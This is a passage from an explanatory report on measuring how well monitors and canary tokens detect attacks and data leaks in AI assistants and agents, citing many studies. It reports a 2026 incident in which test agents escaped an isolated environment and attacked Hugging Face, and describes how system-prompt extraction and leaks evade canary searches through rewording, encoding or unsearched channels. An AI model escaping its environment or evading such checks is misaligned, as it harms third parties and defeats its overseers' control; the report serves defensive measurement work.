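Rare attacks are a further problem for this method, which suits common errors. People would label 220 cases in the 220 steps between the breach of the limit and the alarm. If one message in 1,000 is an attack, there is only about a 20% chance that those cases include any attack, missed or caught. To track missed attacks with this method, an operator would have to apply it to planted attacks or label far more traffic.

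### Watching the scores without labels

Leong's main method uses no new labels. It compares the monitor's most recent 100 scores with scores from ordinary traffic and measures the largest gap between their cumulative distributions (the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic). If 95% of the ordinary scores are below 0.1 but only 70% of the recent ones are, the gap is at least 25 percentage points. The method raises an alarm when the gap is larger than almost all the gaps seen in 50 simulated streams with no change.

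In 800 simulations, Leong switched the traffic abruptly from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones. The detector raised an alarm in all of them, but Leong counts only 694 (86.8%) as valid detections. In the others, the alarm came before the switch, or the detector also raised one on a matching stream with no switch. With a window of 100, the valid detections came an average of about 40 messages after the switch.

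An abrupt and total switch is much easier to detect than a real attack campaign. In a simulation that mixed the two kinds of prompt, changed prompts had to make up at least 20% of traffic before the detector detected the change 80% of the time. CUSUM, a method that adds up small deviations over time, was equally reliable when changed prompts made up 4% of traffic, after about 930 messages. Attacks on the support assistant would have to become about 40 times more common than one in 1,000 to reach 4%.

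Changes in harmless traffic also raise alarms. When Leong added code, creative writing and longer conversations to the harmless prompts, the share of streams with a false alarm rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Resetting the threshold on the new mix lowered it to 2.6%. Leong doesn't claim a proven limit on false alarms over a long deployment, and the measured rates apply only while harmless traffic has the same mix as the traffic used to set the threshold.

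The method has a more basic weakness in finding missed attacks. When Leong streamed in the 22 prompts that had fooled the DeBERTa classifier, the detector monitoring that classifier's scores did not flag them in 38 of 40 trials. The prompts had fooled the classifier because they received ordinary scores. A score monitor can therefore show that traffic has changed, but missed attacks may not change the scores at all.

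### Time to detection

An attack that the monitor misses may still be discovered later, so an operator can also report how long detection takes. Schirmer and colleagues measure this as the average share of an output's steps that the model completes before a correct alarm. In their experiments on mathematical reasoning, a single fixed threshold caught wrong solutions about halfway through, while more complicated sequential tests caught them much later.

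This average includes only the cases that the monitor catches. Averages in days have the same problem. Suppose a company had ten incidents in a year, found eight of them after two days each, and has yet to find the other two. Its mean time to detection is two days. If it finds the other two after 200 days each, the mean rises to 41.6 days. The median is two days in both cases if the company counts undiscovered incidents as longer than any it has found, but to do that it must first estimate how many there are.

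The start and end points also need to be defined, as a 2026 incident at OpenAI shows. Agents under test escaped an isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data sets. The incident arose in internal training and testing, not in a service for customers.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents have reached the internet, and an internal team at OpenAI notices |
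| 4–6 July | A separate incident affects OpenAI's internal systems, and OpenAI responds |
| 8 July | New activity against OpenAI's systems and Hugging Face begins |
| 11–13 July | The attack on Hugging Face takes place |
| 20 July | OpenAI traces the attack to its own agents |

The May date comes from Metz and Stone's *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, and the dates of 4–6 and 8 July come from SC Media's *Black Hat 2026* (2026). OpenAI traced the attack on Hugging Face nine days after it began. The delay is 12 days if counted from 8 July, and 55 if counted from the first known sign in May. But if detection means noticing the agents' unauthorised internet access, OpenAI detected it in May, well before the attack.

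The longest delay was therefore between noticing and acting. *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI saw the behaviour in late May and let the evaluation run. OpenAI's own wording is more cautious than that headline. Metz and Stone quote its report as saying that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". An operator that reports only the time to the first alarm would miss this delay, so it should also record when somebody understood the alarm and when the activity stopped.

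Outside information also helped OpenAI identify the attack. Mediafax's *Un model aflat în testare de OpenAI a compromis infrastructura* reports OpenAI's account that its security team noticed unusual activity while Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack on its own systems. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI learned that its agents were responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some login credentials and was told they had already been cancelled because of the attack. Metz and Stone report that the agents did much of the work within 13 hours. At that speed, a daily review of logs could have helped explain the attack but probably not prevent it.

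The incident cannot be used to calculate a detection rate for OpenAI's production monitors. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company had disabled certain safeguards so that the evaluations would measure what the models could do, and Metz and Stone report that automatic review and blocking were missing. OpenAI later tested its production safeguards against the incident and believes they would have prevented it. This test is useful because nobody designed the attack to suit the monitor. However, it covers a single incident, examined by people who already knew what had happened, and the agents might have behaved differently if something had blocked them early on. OpenAI also warns that the stronger monitoring it has since added for Astra may sometimes stop legitimate work, but it gives no false positive rate.

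## What do canary hits and their absence show?

An operator searching for missed leaks rarely knows what the leaked text will look like. A canary, in the usual sense of a planted marker or fake secret, gives the operator an exact string to search for. A canary hit occurs when that string appears somewhere it should never be.

FINOS's *Data Leakage Prevention and Detection*, guidance from a foundation for open-source software in finance, describes canaries as markers with no legitimate business value, so nobody should have an honest reason to use one. The guidance suggests looking for them in the model's responses, in outside logs and on internet forums. After a hit, the operator should find the source, work out how much leaked and respond, for instance by taking the model out of use.

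### Planting canaries in prompts and workspaces

In *Enhancing Security in LLM Applications*, Gakh and Bahsi (2025) describe how Vigil, an open-source security toolkit, protects a system prompt:

1. When a session starts, Vigil generates a random string of 16 hexadecimal characters (the digits 0–9 and the letters a–f).
2. It adds the string to the top of the system prompt, between fixed marker characters.
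3. It searches the model's replies for the string and raises an alarm if it finds it.
4. It generates a new string for the next session.

Each session has its own canary string, so a hit identifies the session that leaked, and an attacker who has seen one canary can't use it to recognise the next.

The files, settings and notes an agent can read may contain passwords and access keys. A fake credential planted among them as a canary has to look real, because an attacker who recognises it will not use it. In *Caught in the Act(ivation)*, Chauhan and Revankar (2026) point out that canaries made from a template can be recognised by their prefix, length or checksum. For each type of credential, their software instead counts how often one character follows another in real examples and generates new strings with similar patterns. It adds random noise to the counts so that no single real credential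 has much influence on the result.

In the prototype, the agent's tools take real credentials from a separate store, and the fake ones go into the text the model reads. A program searches the agent's replies for the fakes. An operator should replace a fake credential after a hit, because the attacker may now know it is fake and copies in circulation can keep setting off alarms.

The number of fakes matters if some real credentials are visible too. Let the model see m real credentials and k fake ones, and let β be the share of leaked canaries that the search misses. If an attacker who can't tell them apart takes one at random, then

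chance of detection = k ÷ (m + k) × (1 − β).

Suppose a system holds two real credentials and eight fakes, and the alarm misses 1% of the cases where a fake is taken. An attacker who takes one credential at random then has a 79% chance of setting off the alarm, and one who takes all ten is almost certain to. But if a comment in a file shows which password opens the database, the attacker can take only that one, and the chance falls to zero.

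### Canaries in training data

A model can also leak secrets from the data it was trained on. Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, developed a test for this:

1. Choose a sentence with a gap, such as "The random number is …", and fill the gap at random.
2. Insert the sentence into the training data, once or many times.
3. Train a test model with the same settings as the final one.
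4. Calculate how probable the model finds the canary and every other sentence that could have filled the gap, and rank them from most to least probable.

For a later test, the operator should draw new values, in case the old ones have got into other training data.

The result is the canary's exposure:

exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank).

Suppose the support company trains its assistant on old conversations and plants a four-digit code in them. There are 10,000 candidates.

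| Rank of the planted code | Exposure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 13.29 |
| 10 | 9.97 |
| 100 | 6.64 |
| 5,000 | 1.00 |
| 10,000 | 0 |

Each extra point of exposure means the rank has halved. An attacker who tries codes in the model's order would need 100 guesses to reach a code with an exposure of 6.64, compared with an average of about 5,000 without the model.

A code that the model has not memorised can land anywhere in the ranking, so its median exposure is 1. Its mean exposure is higher, at about 1.44, because a few such codes rank very high by chance. *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*, by Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026), therefore treats an exposure of around 1.44 as close to random guessing.

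This difference affects how to read the results in *Decomposing Memorization Reduction in Privacy-Preserving Fine-Tuning of SLMs for CSIRTs*. Kapelinski and Kreutz (2026) trained four small language models on records of software vulnerabilities. They planted 20 canaries, such as invented network addresses, ten times each. They ranked each canary against 100 variants, so the maximum exposure was log₂(101), or 6.66.

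| Model | Mean exposure, ordinary training | Mean exposure, larger batches and compressed weights |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 3.49 | 1.38 |
| VaultGemma 1B | 3.60 | 1.24 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 4.48 | 2.83 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4.98 | 3.20 |

Kapelinski and Kreutz give an exposure of about 1 as the floor for a canary that the model has never seen, but that is the median. The mean for 101 candidates is about 1.40, so the values of 1.38 and 1.24 show no memorisation. The second form of training updated the model about an eighth as often, and reducing the updates alone lowered exposure by a similar amount on average. Adding a formal privacy method as well did not lower it significantly further.

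The maximum exposure depends on the number of candidates, so an exposure of 6 is nearly the maximum here but less than half the maximum for a four-digit code. Exposure also doesn't show whether a model will reveal the secret. In one of Carlini and colleagues' experiments, the planted number 281265017 ranked first among a billion candidates, which gives the maximum exposure of about 30. But the most probable digit after "The random number is" was 0, so a model that always picked the most probable next character would not have produced the canary. Marek and colleagues therefore also use a stricter measure, extractability, which is whether some short opening text makes the model produce the secret when it generates text this way.

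Carlini and colleagues used their test on Smart Compose, Google's tool for completing sentences in emails. Even a canary planted 10,000 times reached an exposure of only 10, which puts it in roughly the top thousandth of candidates. Their extraction methods could not have recovered it. Canaries planted only a few times showed negligible exposure.

A reassuring canary result may not carry over to other secrets in the same data. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B on customers' questions to a bank. Each canary had a four-digit code in the answer the model was trained to produce. When the customer's question also contained the code, the median exposure stayed below 1.2 after 64 repetitions. When the code in the question was hidden, the median reached the maximum of 13.29 by 16 repetitions.

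The explanation seems to be that a model which can read the code in the question learns to copy it instead of memorising it. When Schwarzschild and colleagues put a different code in the question, the model trained on visible codes always reproduced the new one. A tester who prompted this model with the original question would get the planted code back and might wrongly conclude that the model had memorised it.

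The support company could make the opposite mistake. If its canaries were order numbers that customers type and the assistant repeats, exposure would probably be low. But if the company had removed a lookup result from the training data and left the answer in, the assistant might still memorise the delivery address it had looked up.

Exposure also depends on when canaries appear in training and which other canaries are present. In a small Qwen model, moving eight repetitions from the first fifth of training to the last fifth raised the median exposure from 3.26 to 6.80. In GPT-OSS-20B, canaries repeated four times had a median exposure of 3.36 when all the canaries had four repetitions, but 13.29 when the training data also contained canaries with other repetition counts. A tester who adds canaries for precision can therefore change the quantity they are measuring. Schwarzschild and colleagues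 conclude that low risk under one test design is not enough evidence of low risk under another.

### What to divide the hits by

A canary hit rate is the number of hits divided by a total, and operators can choose among several totals. *CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) gives an example. Companies sometimes sort users' conversations into clusters by topic and publish a summary of each cluster, so that staff or researchers can study how people use a product without reading the private conversations themselves. Mehta generated 3,000 artificial conversations and planted fake email addresses, phone numbers and similar strings in about 60% of them. Software then sorted the conversations into 54 clusters and wrote summaries that quoted examples.

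| What counts as one case | Leaked | Total | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A canary in a conversation | 51 | 1,835 | 2.8% |
| A cluster containing at least one canary | 50 | 52 | 96.2% |

Both rates describe the same summaries. Each cluster contained about 35 canaries on average, and its summary typically revealed one of them. If the clusters were twice as large and the summaries quoted no more than before, the first rate would halve, although each summary would leak just as much. The second rate depends on how many canaries the tester plants. If 6% of conversations had contained canaries, far fewer summaries would probably have quoted one, even if the software copied text just as often.

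The 2.8% figure is the relevant one for a user wondering whether a summary will reveal their own email address. Nearly every summary revealed somebody's data, so a company deciding whether to publish the summaries should look at the 96.2% figure.

Mehta then tested a defence that withholds clusters of fewer than 25 conversations and removes anything that looks like an email address, a phone number or a canary. No canaries leaked, but withholding the small clusters reduced the totals to 1,699 canaries and 32 clusters. By the rule of three, zero leaks in 32 summaries could still mean a true rate of up to about 9%. The test also favours the defence, because the filter looks for the same kinds of string that Mehta planted. Mehta acknowledges that such a filter would miss a description that identifies someone without using a standard format.

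Other tests divide the hits by the number of leaks known to have happened. The rate then measures how well the canary detects leaks, so a high rate is good, but it is bad if the hits are divided by the number of canaries planted. If the denominator isn't given, a "canary hit rate of 90%" could mean that the canary detected 90% of known leaks or that 90% of the planted canaries leaked.

### How often a leak carries its canary

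Gakh and Bahsi measured canary hits as a share of known leaks. They wrote 1,000 prompts for each of 11 classes of attack, ranging from plain requests to combinations of several tricks, and checked that every prompt made an assistant based on GPT-3.5-turbo reveal its system prompt. They also added 1,000 harmless prompts. They then tested the canary checks in Vigil and in Rebuff, a similar toolkit that uses an 8-character string as its canary.

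Vigil's check caught none of the leaks, and Rebuff's caught between 0% and 1%, depending on the class. The model had revealed its instructions but left out the canary. Gakh and Bahsi suspect that the model didn't treat a random string at the top of the prompt as part of its instructions. Moving the string to the middle of the prompt did not help Vigil, apparently because Vigil's marker characters look like comment markers in code.

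The repair adds an instruction to the system prompt to treat the string as a secret and include it only when someone asks for the system prompt. With this instruction, Rebuff's check caught 41% of leaks from plain requests and up to 94% in the other classes. The average over all 11 classes was 72%, so more than a quarter of the leaks still went unnoticed.

The repaired check relies on the model following an instruction during an attack designed to make it ignore instructions. An attacker who knows about the line could ask for everything except the secret. The results also come from one old model. Only about 2% of the same attacks worked on GPT-4o and 19% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and newer models might handle the canary differently. An operator can test this by making its own assistant reveal its prompt a few hundred times and counting how often the canary appears in the output.

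Gakh and Bahsi note that searching replies for the system prompt itself takes more computing than searching for a canary, but still works when the model leaves the canary out.

Chauhan and Revankar's results show how much the detection rate of fake credentials depends on the test.

| Test of the canary search | Share detected |
|---|---|
| One leaked canary | 99% |
| Single-message attacks from public benchmarks | 30% |
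| Slow leaks in 50 conversations of 20 turns | 6% |

The 99% figure applies when a canary has already leaked. The 30% figure is a share of attack prompts. Some of those prompts may have extracted nothing, and others may have produced an encoded or reworded secret. In the slow leaks, the agent gave away a little information at a time, so the complete string might never appear in any one reply. The 6% figure is three conversations out of 50, all artificial.

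Adding a weak canary search to another monitor can still improve detection. An input filter caught 60% of the single-message attacks, and the two together caught 82%. They would have caught 72% if their successes had been independent, so the canary search mostly caught attacks that the filter missed. The combination flagged 15% of harmless prompts, all because of the filter.

### Do canaries have zero false positives?

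Chauhan and Revankar's canary search flagged none of 1,000 harmless prompts, which fits the common claim that canaries produce no false positives. By the rule of three, however, that result is also consistent with a true false positive rate of up to 0.3%.

Chance matches are very unlikely. An 8-character hexadecimal string has about 4.3 billion possible values. If the support assistant's replies contained a million other random strings of this kind in a month, the chance that any of them matched the canary for its session would be about one in 4,300. With 16-character strings, it would be about one in 18 trillion.

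However, a canary hit can occur without any attack or leak. The company's testers may ask the assistant to recite its system prompt. A debugging tool may copy whole prompts into a log, where a search finds every canary in them. A backup program may copy a folder of fake passwords, or an administrator may open a file in it while looking for something else. The canary is correctly detected in all of these cases, but an alarm reporting data theft would be false.

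Suppose the company runs 200,000 sessions in a month and gets 12 hits, including three from its testers and two from a new debugging log. Those five false alarms give a false positive rate of 0.0025%, which many reports would round to zero, but they make up 42% of the hits. A laboratory test on harmless prompts will not reveal this problem because it has no testers, logs or backups. The company can reduce false alarms by giving testers their own canaries and keeping a list of places where copies are allowed.

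Gakh and Bahsi's repair adds a possible source of false alarms, because a model told that it has a secret may mention it in an ordinary reply. They worded the instruction to prevent this. They don't report a separate false positive rate for the repaired check. It can't have been above 1.6% on the harmless prompts they tested, because that was the rate for a combination of detectors that raised an alarm whenever the check did.

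### What canaries miss

An exact search fails if the agent alters the string when leaking it. The agent might reverse it, encode it in a format such as Base64, or spread it over several messages. Gakh and Bahsi cite attacks that make a model reveal its system prompt with the words in reverse order, which the attacker can later restore. The search program can try common encodings, but not every possible one.

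Partial leaks are easier to deal with. A 16-character canary contains nine overlapping 8-character pieces, and the program can search for each of them. A random 8-character string has about a two-in-a-billion chance of matching one, so this adds very few false alarms. But it can't detect a leak that paraphrases the refund rules and leaves the canary out.

The string may also leave by a channel that nobody searches. Chauhan and Revankar's prototype searches the agent's replies but not the data it sends to its tools, which they call a severe blind spot because agents often use credentials there. An operator can partly compensate by setting up the fake credential so that any attempt to log in with it raises an alarm. The alarm works even if the credential left in encoded form or by an unknown route, as long as the attacker tries to use it.

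Most secrets don't carry a canary. A marker in the system prompt can't show that the assistant has told one customer another's address. The company could add fake customers to its database, so that, say, 100 of its 100,000 records are fake. If the assistant reveals one random record, there is a 0.1% chance that it is fake. If a thief copies 1,000 random records, the chance that at least one is fake rises to about 63%, and a copy of the whole database contains all 100. Fake records are therefore good at revealing bulk theft but almost always miss the small leaks that an assistant is most likely to cause.

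### Estimating leaks from hits

An operator can correct for some of these gaps. Let c be the share of leaks that carry a canary, and s the share of those leaks that pass through a channel the operator searches. If the search recognises every canary it encounters, then

estimated leaks = hits ÷ (c × s).

Suppose 12 hits remain after the company has excluded tests, logs and authorised copies. If 60% of leaks carry the canary and the company searches the channels that half of these leaks use, each leak has a 30% chance of producing a hit. The estimate is 12 ÷ 0.3 = 40 leaks, 28 of which the company hasn't seen. If the search detects only 80% of the canaries in those channels, the estimate rises to 50.

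The result is imprecise. Because of chance variation, a count of 12 has a 95% interval of about 6 to 21, which corresponds to 21 to 70 leaks. The two shares are also uncertain. If c could be anywhere from 40% to 80% and s from 30% to 70%, the same 12 hits could mean 21 to 100 leaks.

The company can estimate c by staging leaks, as Gakh and Bahsi did, and counting how many carry the canary. The value of s is harder to estimate because it depends on how many leaks use channels that nobody is searching. Staged leaks can show which channels are possible but not how often real leaks use them.

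The same reasoning applies when there are no hits. If each leak has a 30% chance of producing a hit, eight leaks would all go unnoticed about 6% of the time, so a month without hits doesn't rule out eight leaks. Suppose the company thinks there is a 20% chance that its system prompt leaked once during the month. A month without hits would lower that to about 15% if the canary catches 30% of leaks, and to about 7% if it catches 72%. It would stay at about 20% with Vigil's default check, which caught none of 11,000 leaks.

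A rise in hits is also ambiguous. Suppose the number goes from 12 to 18 the following month.

| What changed | Leaks carrying the canary | Of these, in searched channels | Hits | Estimated leaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First month | 60% | 50% | 12 | 40 |
| More leaks | 60% | 50% | 18 | 60 |
| Search covers more channels | 60% | 90% | 18 | 33 |
| More secrets carry a canary | 90% | 50% | 18 | 40 |

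Hits rise by half in each of the last three rows, but leaks increase in only one of them. When the company searches more channels, the estimated number of leaks falls. Dividing hits by sessions doesn't solve this, because the number of sessions doesn't measure how much the company searched. A manager rewarded for a low hit rate could lower it by searching less.

To see whether leaks are increasing, the company can compare hits from only the channels it searched in both months, using canaries planted in the same way. Suppose 11 of the 18 hits came from the old channels and seven from new ones. The comparable figures are then 12 for the first month and 11 for the second, which doesn't suggest an increase. The seven hits from new channels are still leaks that need fixing, and similar leaks may have gone undetected the month before.

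## How is the extent of a leak measured?

The estimates so far treat all leaks alike, but one leak may reveal a postcode and another a customer's whole file. To measure the extent of leaks, an operator can count the secrets that leaked, the runs in which something leaked, or the channels involved. The operator can also calculate how much an attacker learned.

### Counting by secret and by run

Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, test personal AI agents that hold one person's private data while another person tries to get it. They use two leak rates:

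- item-level leak rate: the share of secrets that leak, averaged over all runs
- run-level leak rate: the share of runs in which at least one secret leaks (they call this the binary-level rate).

Suppose the support company tests its assistant in ten runs, and in each run the assistant holds ten secrets about a customer.

| What happens | Item-level leak rate | Run-level leak rate |
|---|---|---|
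| One run leaks all ten secrets, the others leak none | 10 of 100 = 10% | 1 of 10 = 10% |
| Every run leaks one secret | 10 of 100 = 10% | 10 of 10 = 100% |

The first assistant rarely leaks but reveals a lot when it does, while the second leaks a little in every run. The item-level rate alone can't distinguish them. The run-level rate doesn't measure how much each run leaks, so the second assistant's rate would still be 100% if every run leaked all ten secrets.

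Dividing the item-level rate by the run-level rate gives the average share of secrets that a leaking run reveals, which is 100% for the first assistant and 10% for the second. In one of Shim and colleagues' tests, the item-level rate was 89.9% and the run-level rate was 97.8%, so a leaking run revealed about 92% of its secrets on average. In another, the rates were 3.6% and 5.8%, so the average share was about 62%.

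The item-level rate should never exceed the run-level rate, because each leaking run adds one point to the run-level total and at most one point to the item-level total. A few of the published pairs break this rule by less than half a percentage point, such as 43.8% by item and 43.6% by run, so the calculation must have differed slightly from the published formulas.

Both rates also give every test scenario equal weight. If one scenario has a single secret that always leaks and another has nine that never do, the item-level rate is 50%, whereas pooling all ten secrets would give 10%.

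### How early secrets leak

Shim and colleagues also report leak velocity, a measure from an earlier benchmark. If a secret first leaks at the agent's l-th monitored action, it scores

1 ÷ (1 + ln l),

where ln is the natural logarithm. A secret that never leaks scores 0, and the leak velocity is the average over all secrets.

| Action at which the secret leaks | Score |
|---|---|
| 1st | 1.00 |
| 2nd | 0.59 |
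| 5th | 0.38 |
| 10th | 0.30 |
| 20th | 0.25 |

Leak velocity depends on how many secrets leak as well as how early they leak. A value of 0.30 could mean that every secret leaked at the tenth action, or that 30% leaked at the first action and the rest never did. Dividing leak velocity by the item-level leak rate gives the average score of the secrets that did leak. For two of the attacks on the same defence, this average is 0.96 and 0.56. The first attack got nearly all the secrets it obtained at the agent's first monitored action, while the second typically needed about two actions.

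The formula gives much more weight to the difference between the first and second actions than to the difference between the tenth and twentieth. That may not suit an operator whose reviewers need about five actions to step in. The share of secrets that leak before the fifth action would be more useful to that operator and easier to explain.

### Leaks between agents

Leak rates also depend on where the tester looks. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) examines systems in which one agent delegates work to another. It distinguishes seven channels: the final output, messages between agents, tool inputs, tool outputs, shared memory, system logs and saved files.

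Each of the 1,000 scenarios lists sensitive fields, typically 29, of which the task needs about three. For example, an agent that schedules a medical appointment needs the patient's name and preferred times, but not the diagnosis. A channel counts as leaking if it contains any sensitive field that the task doesn't need.

The benchmark looks for leaks in three tiers:

1. It searches for planted canary strings.
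2. It searches for identifiers with a known format, such as card numbers.
3. A language model acting as judge looks for the same information in different words.

Between October 2025 and January 2026, El Yagoubi and colleagues ran the scenarios on five models from 2024, so newer models may behave differently. The table shows the share of runs with a leak in each of two channels. The last column is calculated from their figures.

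| Model | Final output | Messages between agents | Leaking runs that a check of final outputs would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.3% | 28.1% | 88% |
| GPT-4o | 17.2% | 76.8% | 78% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.9% | 67.8% | 61% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 41.2% | 75.3% | 45% |
| Mistral Large | 47.5% | 96.2% | 51% |
| All five | 27.2% | 68.8% | 61% |

Claude leaked least in both channels, but checking only final outputs would have missed a larger share of leaking runs for Claude than for any other model tested. When a model is careful about what it tells the user, such a check can make it seem safer than it is.

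In El Yagoubi and colleagues' experiments, checking only final outputs would have missed about 61% of the runs that leaked. Of 4,979 runs, about 3,430 leaked, and 2,076 of those had a clean final output but a leak in a message or in shared memory. The paper says that such checks miss 41.7% of violations, but 41.7% is the share of all runs, including those that didn't leak, and the correct figure supports its argument more strongly.

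In the same scenarios, a single agent leaked in 43.2% of final outputs. With two agents, only 27.2% of final outputs leaked, but 68.9% of runs leaked through at least one of the final output, messages and shared memory. Whether the second agent makes the system safer therefore depends on who can read the messages and shared memory.

Even the 68.9% figure leaves out four channels. In a smaller test of 100 scenarios per model, agents passed sensitive data to outside tools in 62% to 86% of scenarios, depending on the model, and sensitive data appeared in system logs more often than that. A reviewer who read only the final outputs would have missed most of these leaks.

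The judge's errors affect the rates too. On 1,000 labelled pieces of text, it missed 7.4% of leaks and flagged 4.8% of clean text. El Yagoubi and colleagues conclude that their leak rates are, if anything, too low. That is true only of the higher ones. If the judge made errors at these rates on each channel of each run, then

true rate = (measured rate − 4.8%) ÷ (92.6% − 4.8%).

The rate for messages would rise from 68.8% to about 73%, but the rate for final outputs would fall from 27.2% to about 25.5%. Claude's rate of 3.3% for final outputs is below the judge's false positive rate, so it could consist entirely of false alarms. But a human expert confirmed 94 of 100 detected leaks, which suggests that false alarms do not explain the main results.

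### Partial leaks

The judge in *AgentLeak* detected about four in five of the leaks that El Yagoubi and colleagues sorted by tier. Some of these revealed only part of a secret, such as the fact that an account held over $50,000 rather than its exact balance. A count by channel records a partial disclosure as one leak, the same as a full disclosure.

In *Measuring the LEAK*, Staples, Cook and Hakak (2026) propose a score for partial disclosure called the Level of Exposed Actionable Knowledge (LEAK). It applies to jailbreaks and measures how much of a harmful request the model fulfils, not whether the model reveals stored secrets. They divide the attacker's goal into components and give each a weighted score for how fully the answer exposes it.

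Suppose a request has three components with weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The model explains all of the first, half of the second and none of the third. A simple weighted sum gives a score of 0.5 + 0.15 + 0 = 0.65. To calculate an attack success rate, a tester would count the same answer as either a success or a failure, depending on the threshold they chose.

Measuring a leak requires judging how fully each component is exposed. Staples and colleagues compared language-model judges with software that measures how similar two texts are in characters or in meaning. The software that compared meanings had trouble telling malicious content from harmless discussion of the same subject. The judges did better, distinguishing components that should score high from those that should score low with 80% to 98% accuracy across 41 components from phishing, car theft, malware and bullying. The best judge,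 Qwen 8B, reached 97.56%, or 40 of 41.

With only 41 components, the true accuracy of Qwen 8B could be as low as about 87%. Sorting components into high and low is also easier than the metric's actual task, which is estimating how much of a component the answer exposes. A judge could sort all 41 correctly and still be unable to distinguish a half-exposed component from one that is three-quarters exposed.

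A company could score stored secrets in the same way, for instance by dividing a delivery address into house number, street and town. But a weighted sum gives each part a fixed value, while a house number is almost useless alone and quite useful to someone who already has the street and town.

### Subtracting a baseline

An agent's behaviour can match a secret by coincidence. Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues (2026) correct for this in *AgentTell*. In their test, an agent reads a private fact about its user on one website, then has to choose an option on a second website, which can see the choice. Each possible value of the fact has a matching option, and at least one other option reveals nothing.

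Shahriar and colleagues run the second step in two ways. In "loaded" sessions the agent has read the private fact, and in "cold" sessions it hasn't. The leakage score, in percentage points, is

share of loaded sessions with the matching choice − share of cold sessions with that choice.

Suppose the user has a Plus subscription, and the agent opens the help page for Plus subscribers in 70% of loaded sessions and 20% of cold sessions. The leakage score is then 50 percentage points. Using the raw rate of 70% would overstate the leak, because the agent sometimes opens the page even without the secret.

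Across the benchmark, agents chose the matching option in 61.1% of loaded sessions. The average leakage score ranged from 53.4 to 65.7 points across six models, so coincidence explains little of the raw rate. It could easily explain more in a test with fewer options or an obvious favourite.

A score near zero is harder to interpret. Shahriar and colleagues point out that a 95% interval that includes zero does not rule out a leak. The test may be too small to detect one. The score also averages over the possible values of the secret, so a positive score for one value can cancel a negative score for another. A negative score can also indicate a leak. If an agent consistently avoided the option that matched its user's subscription, a website that knew this could work out the subscription.

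### Leakage in bits

Information theory has a more general way to measure what an attacker learns. It begins with entropy, the measure of uncertainty that Gu and colleagues applied to alarms. If a secret S takes the value s with probability p(s), its entropy in bits is

H(S) = −Σ p(s) × log₂ p(s).

A random four-digit code has 10,000 equally likely values, so its entropy is log₂(10,000) = 13.29 bits. If the support assistant reveals the first digit, 1,000 values remain and the entropy falls to 9.97 bits, so the assistant has leaked 3.32 bits.

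In general, the leak is the uncertainty before the attacker sees the output O, minus the average uncertainty afterwards:

I(S; O) = H(S) − H(S|O).

This quantity is called mutual information. *Bits Leaked per Query* (2025) applies it to language models, defining the bits leaked per query as the mutual information between what the attacker observes and the property the attacker wants to learn.

An average can hide a serious leak, as Smith showed in 2009 with two short programs. Lecture slides from Aarhus University's *Quantitative security* (2025) reproduce the argument, in which the secret is a random 64-bit number.

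- Program 1 outputs the whole secret if its last three bits are all 0, which happens one time in eight. Otherwise it outputs the number 1.
- Program 2 always outputs the last nine bits of the secret.

Program 1 leaks all 64 bits of the secret an eighth of the time and very little otherwise, and its mutual information is 8.17 bits. Program 2 leaks exactly nine bits, so it is slightly worse by mutual information. But an attacker who sees the output of Program 1 can name the whole secret at least one time in eight. An attacker who sees the output of Program 2 still has to guess 55 bits, and the chance of guessing them correctly is about one in 36 quadrillion.

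Like the two assistants at the start of this section, one program usually reveals almost nothing but sometimes reveals everything, and the other always reveals a little.

Smith's alternative is min-entropy, which depends only on the attacker's best single guess. Min-entropy leakage is

log₂(chance of guessing the secret after seeing the output ÷ chance before).

For Program 1, the attacker's chance of obtaining the whole secret in one guess rises from 1 in 2^64 to about 1 in 2^3, so the leakage is about 61 bits. For Program 2, it is nine bits. The measure now ranks the programs by this chance.

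Like the leakage score in *AgentTell*, min-entropy leakage compares behaviour with a baseline, but it divides instead of subtracting. This matters when the baseline is low. If a transcript raises an attacker's chance of guessing a code from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, the difference is about one percentage point, but the leakage is 6.6 bits. A rise from 50% to 60% is ten percentage points but only 0.26 bits.

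An operator can estimate these chances by asking a simulated attacker to guess planted secrets with and without the transcript, though a real attacker might guess better. Mutual information is usually harder to estimate, because it requires the probabilities of all possible secrets and outputs, and an assistant can word its answer in countless ways.

### What the attacker can do with a leak

Min-entropy leakage assumes that the attacker gets one guess and faces no penalty for a wrong one. Program 3 in Smith's paper shows why this matters. It always reveals all but the last three bits of the secret, so eight values remain possible. The attacker's chance of guessing the secret in one try is one in eight and the leakage is about 61 bits, both the same as for Program 1.

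Gaboardi and Stoughton compare these two programs in *Quantitative Information Flow*, a set of lecture slides, and ask whether equal scores are reasonable. They introduce gain functions, which give the attacker's gain for each possible action and value of the secret. The leak is measured by the highest gain the attacker can expect from it. The table applies three gain functions to Smith's programs. In the last column, a correct guess gains 1, a wrong guess loses 1, and the attacker may decline to guess.

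| | One free guess | Eight free guesses | One guess, with a penalty if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program 1: everything, one time in eight | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Program 2: nine bits, always | almost 0 | almost 0 | 0 |
| Program 3: all but three bits, always | 0.125 | 1 | 0 |

An attacker who is allowed eight guesses always gets the secret from Program 3. If a wrong guess locks the account or alerts the owner, Program 1 is more dangerous. An attacker using Program 1 can wait until the whole secret appears and will know when it has, while an attacker using Program 3 would guess wrong seven times in eight and does better not to guess. The same leak can therefore be harmless or disastrous, depending on how many login attempts a system allows.

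### Equal leaks and unequal harm

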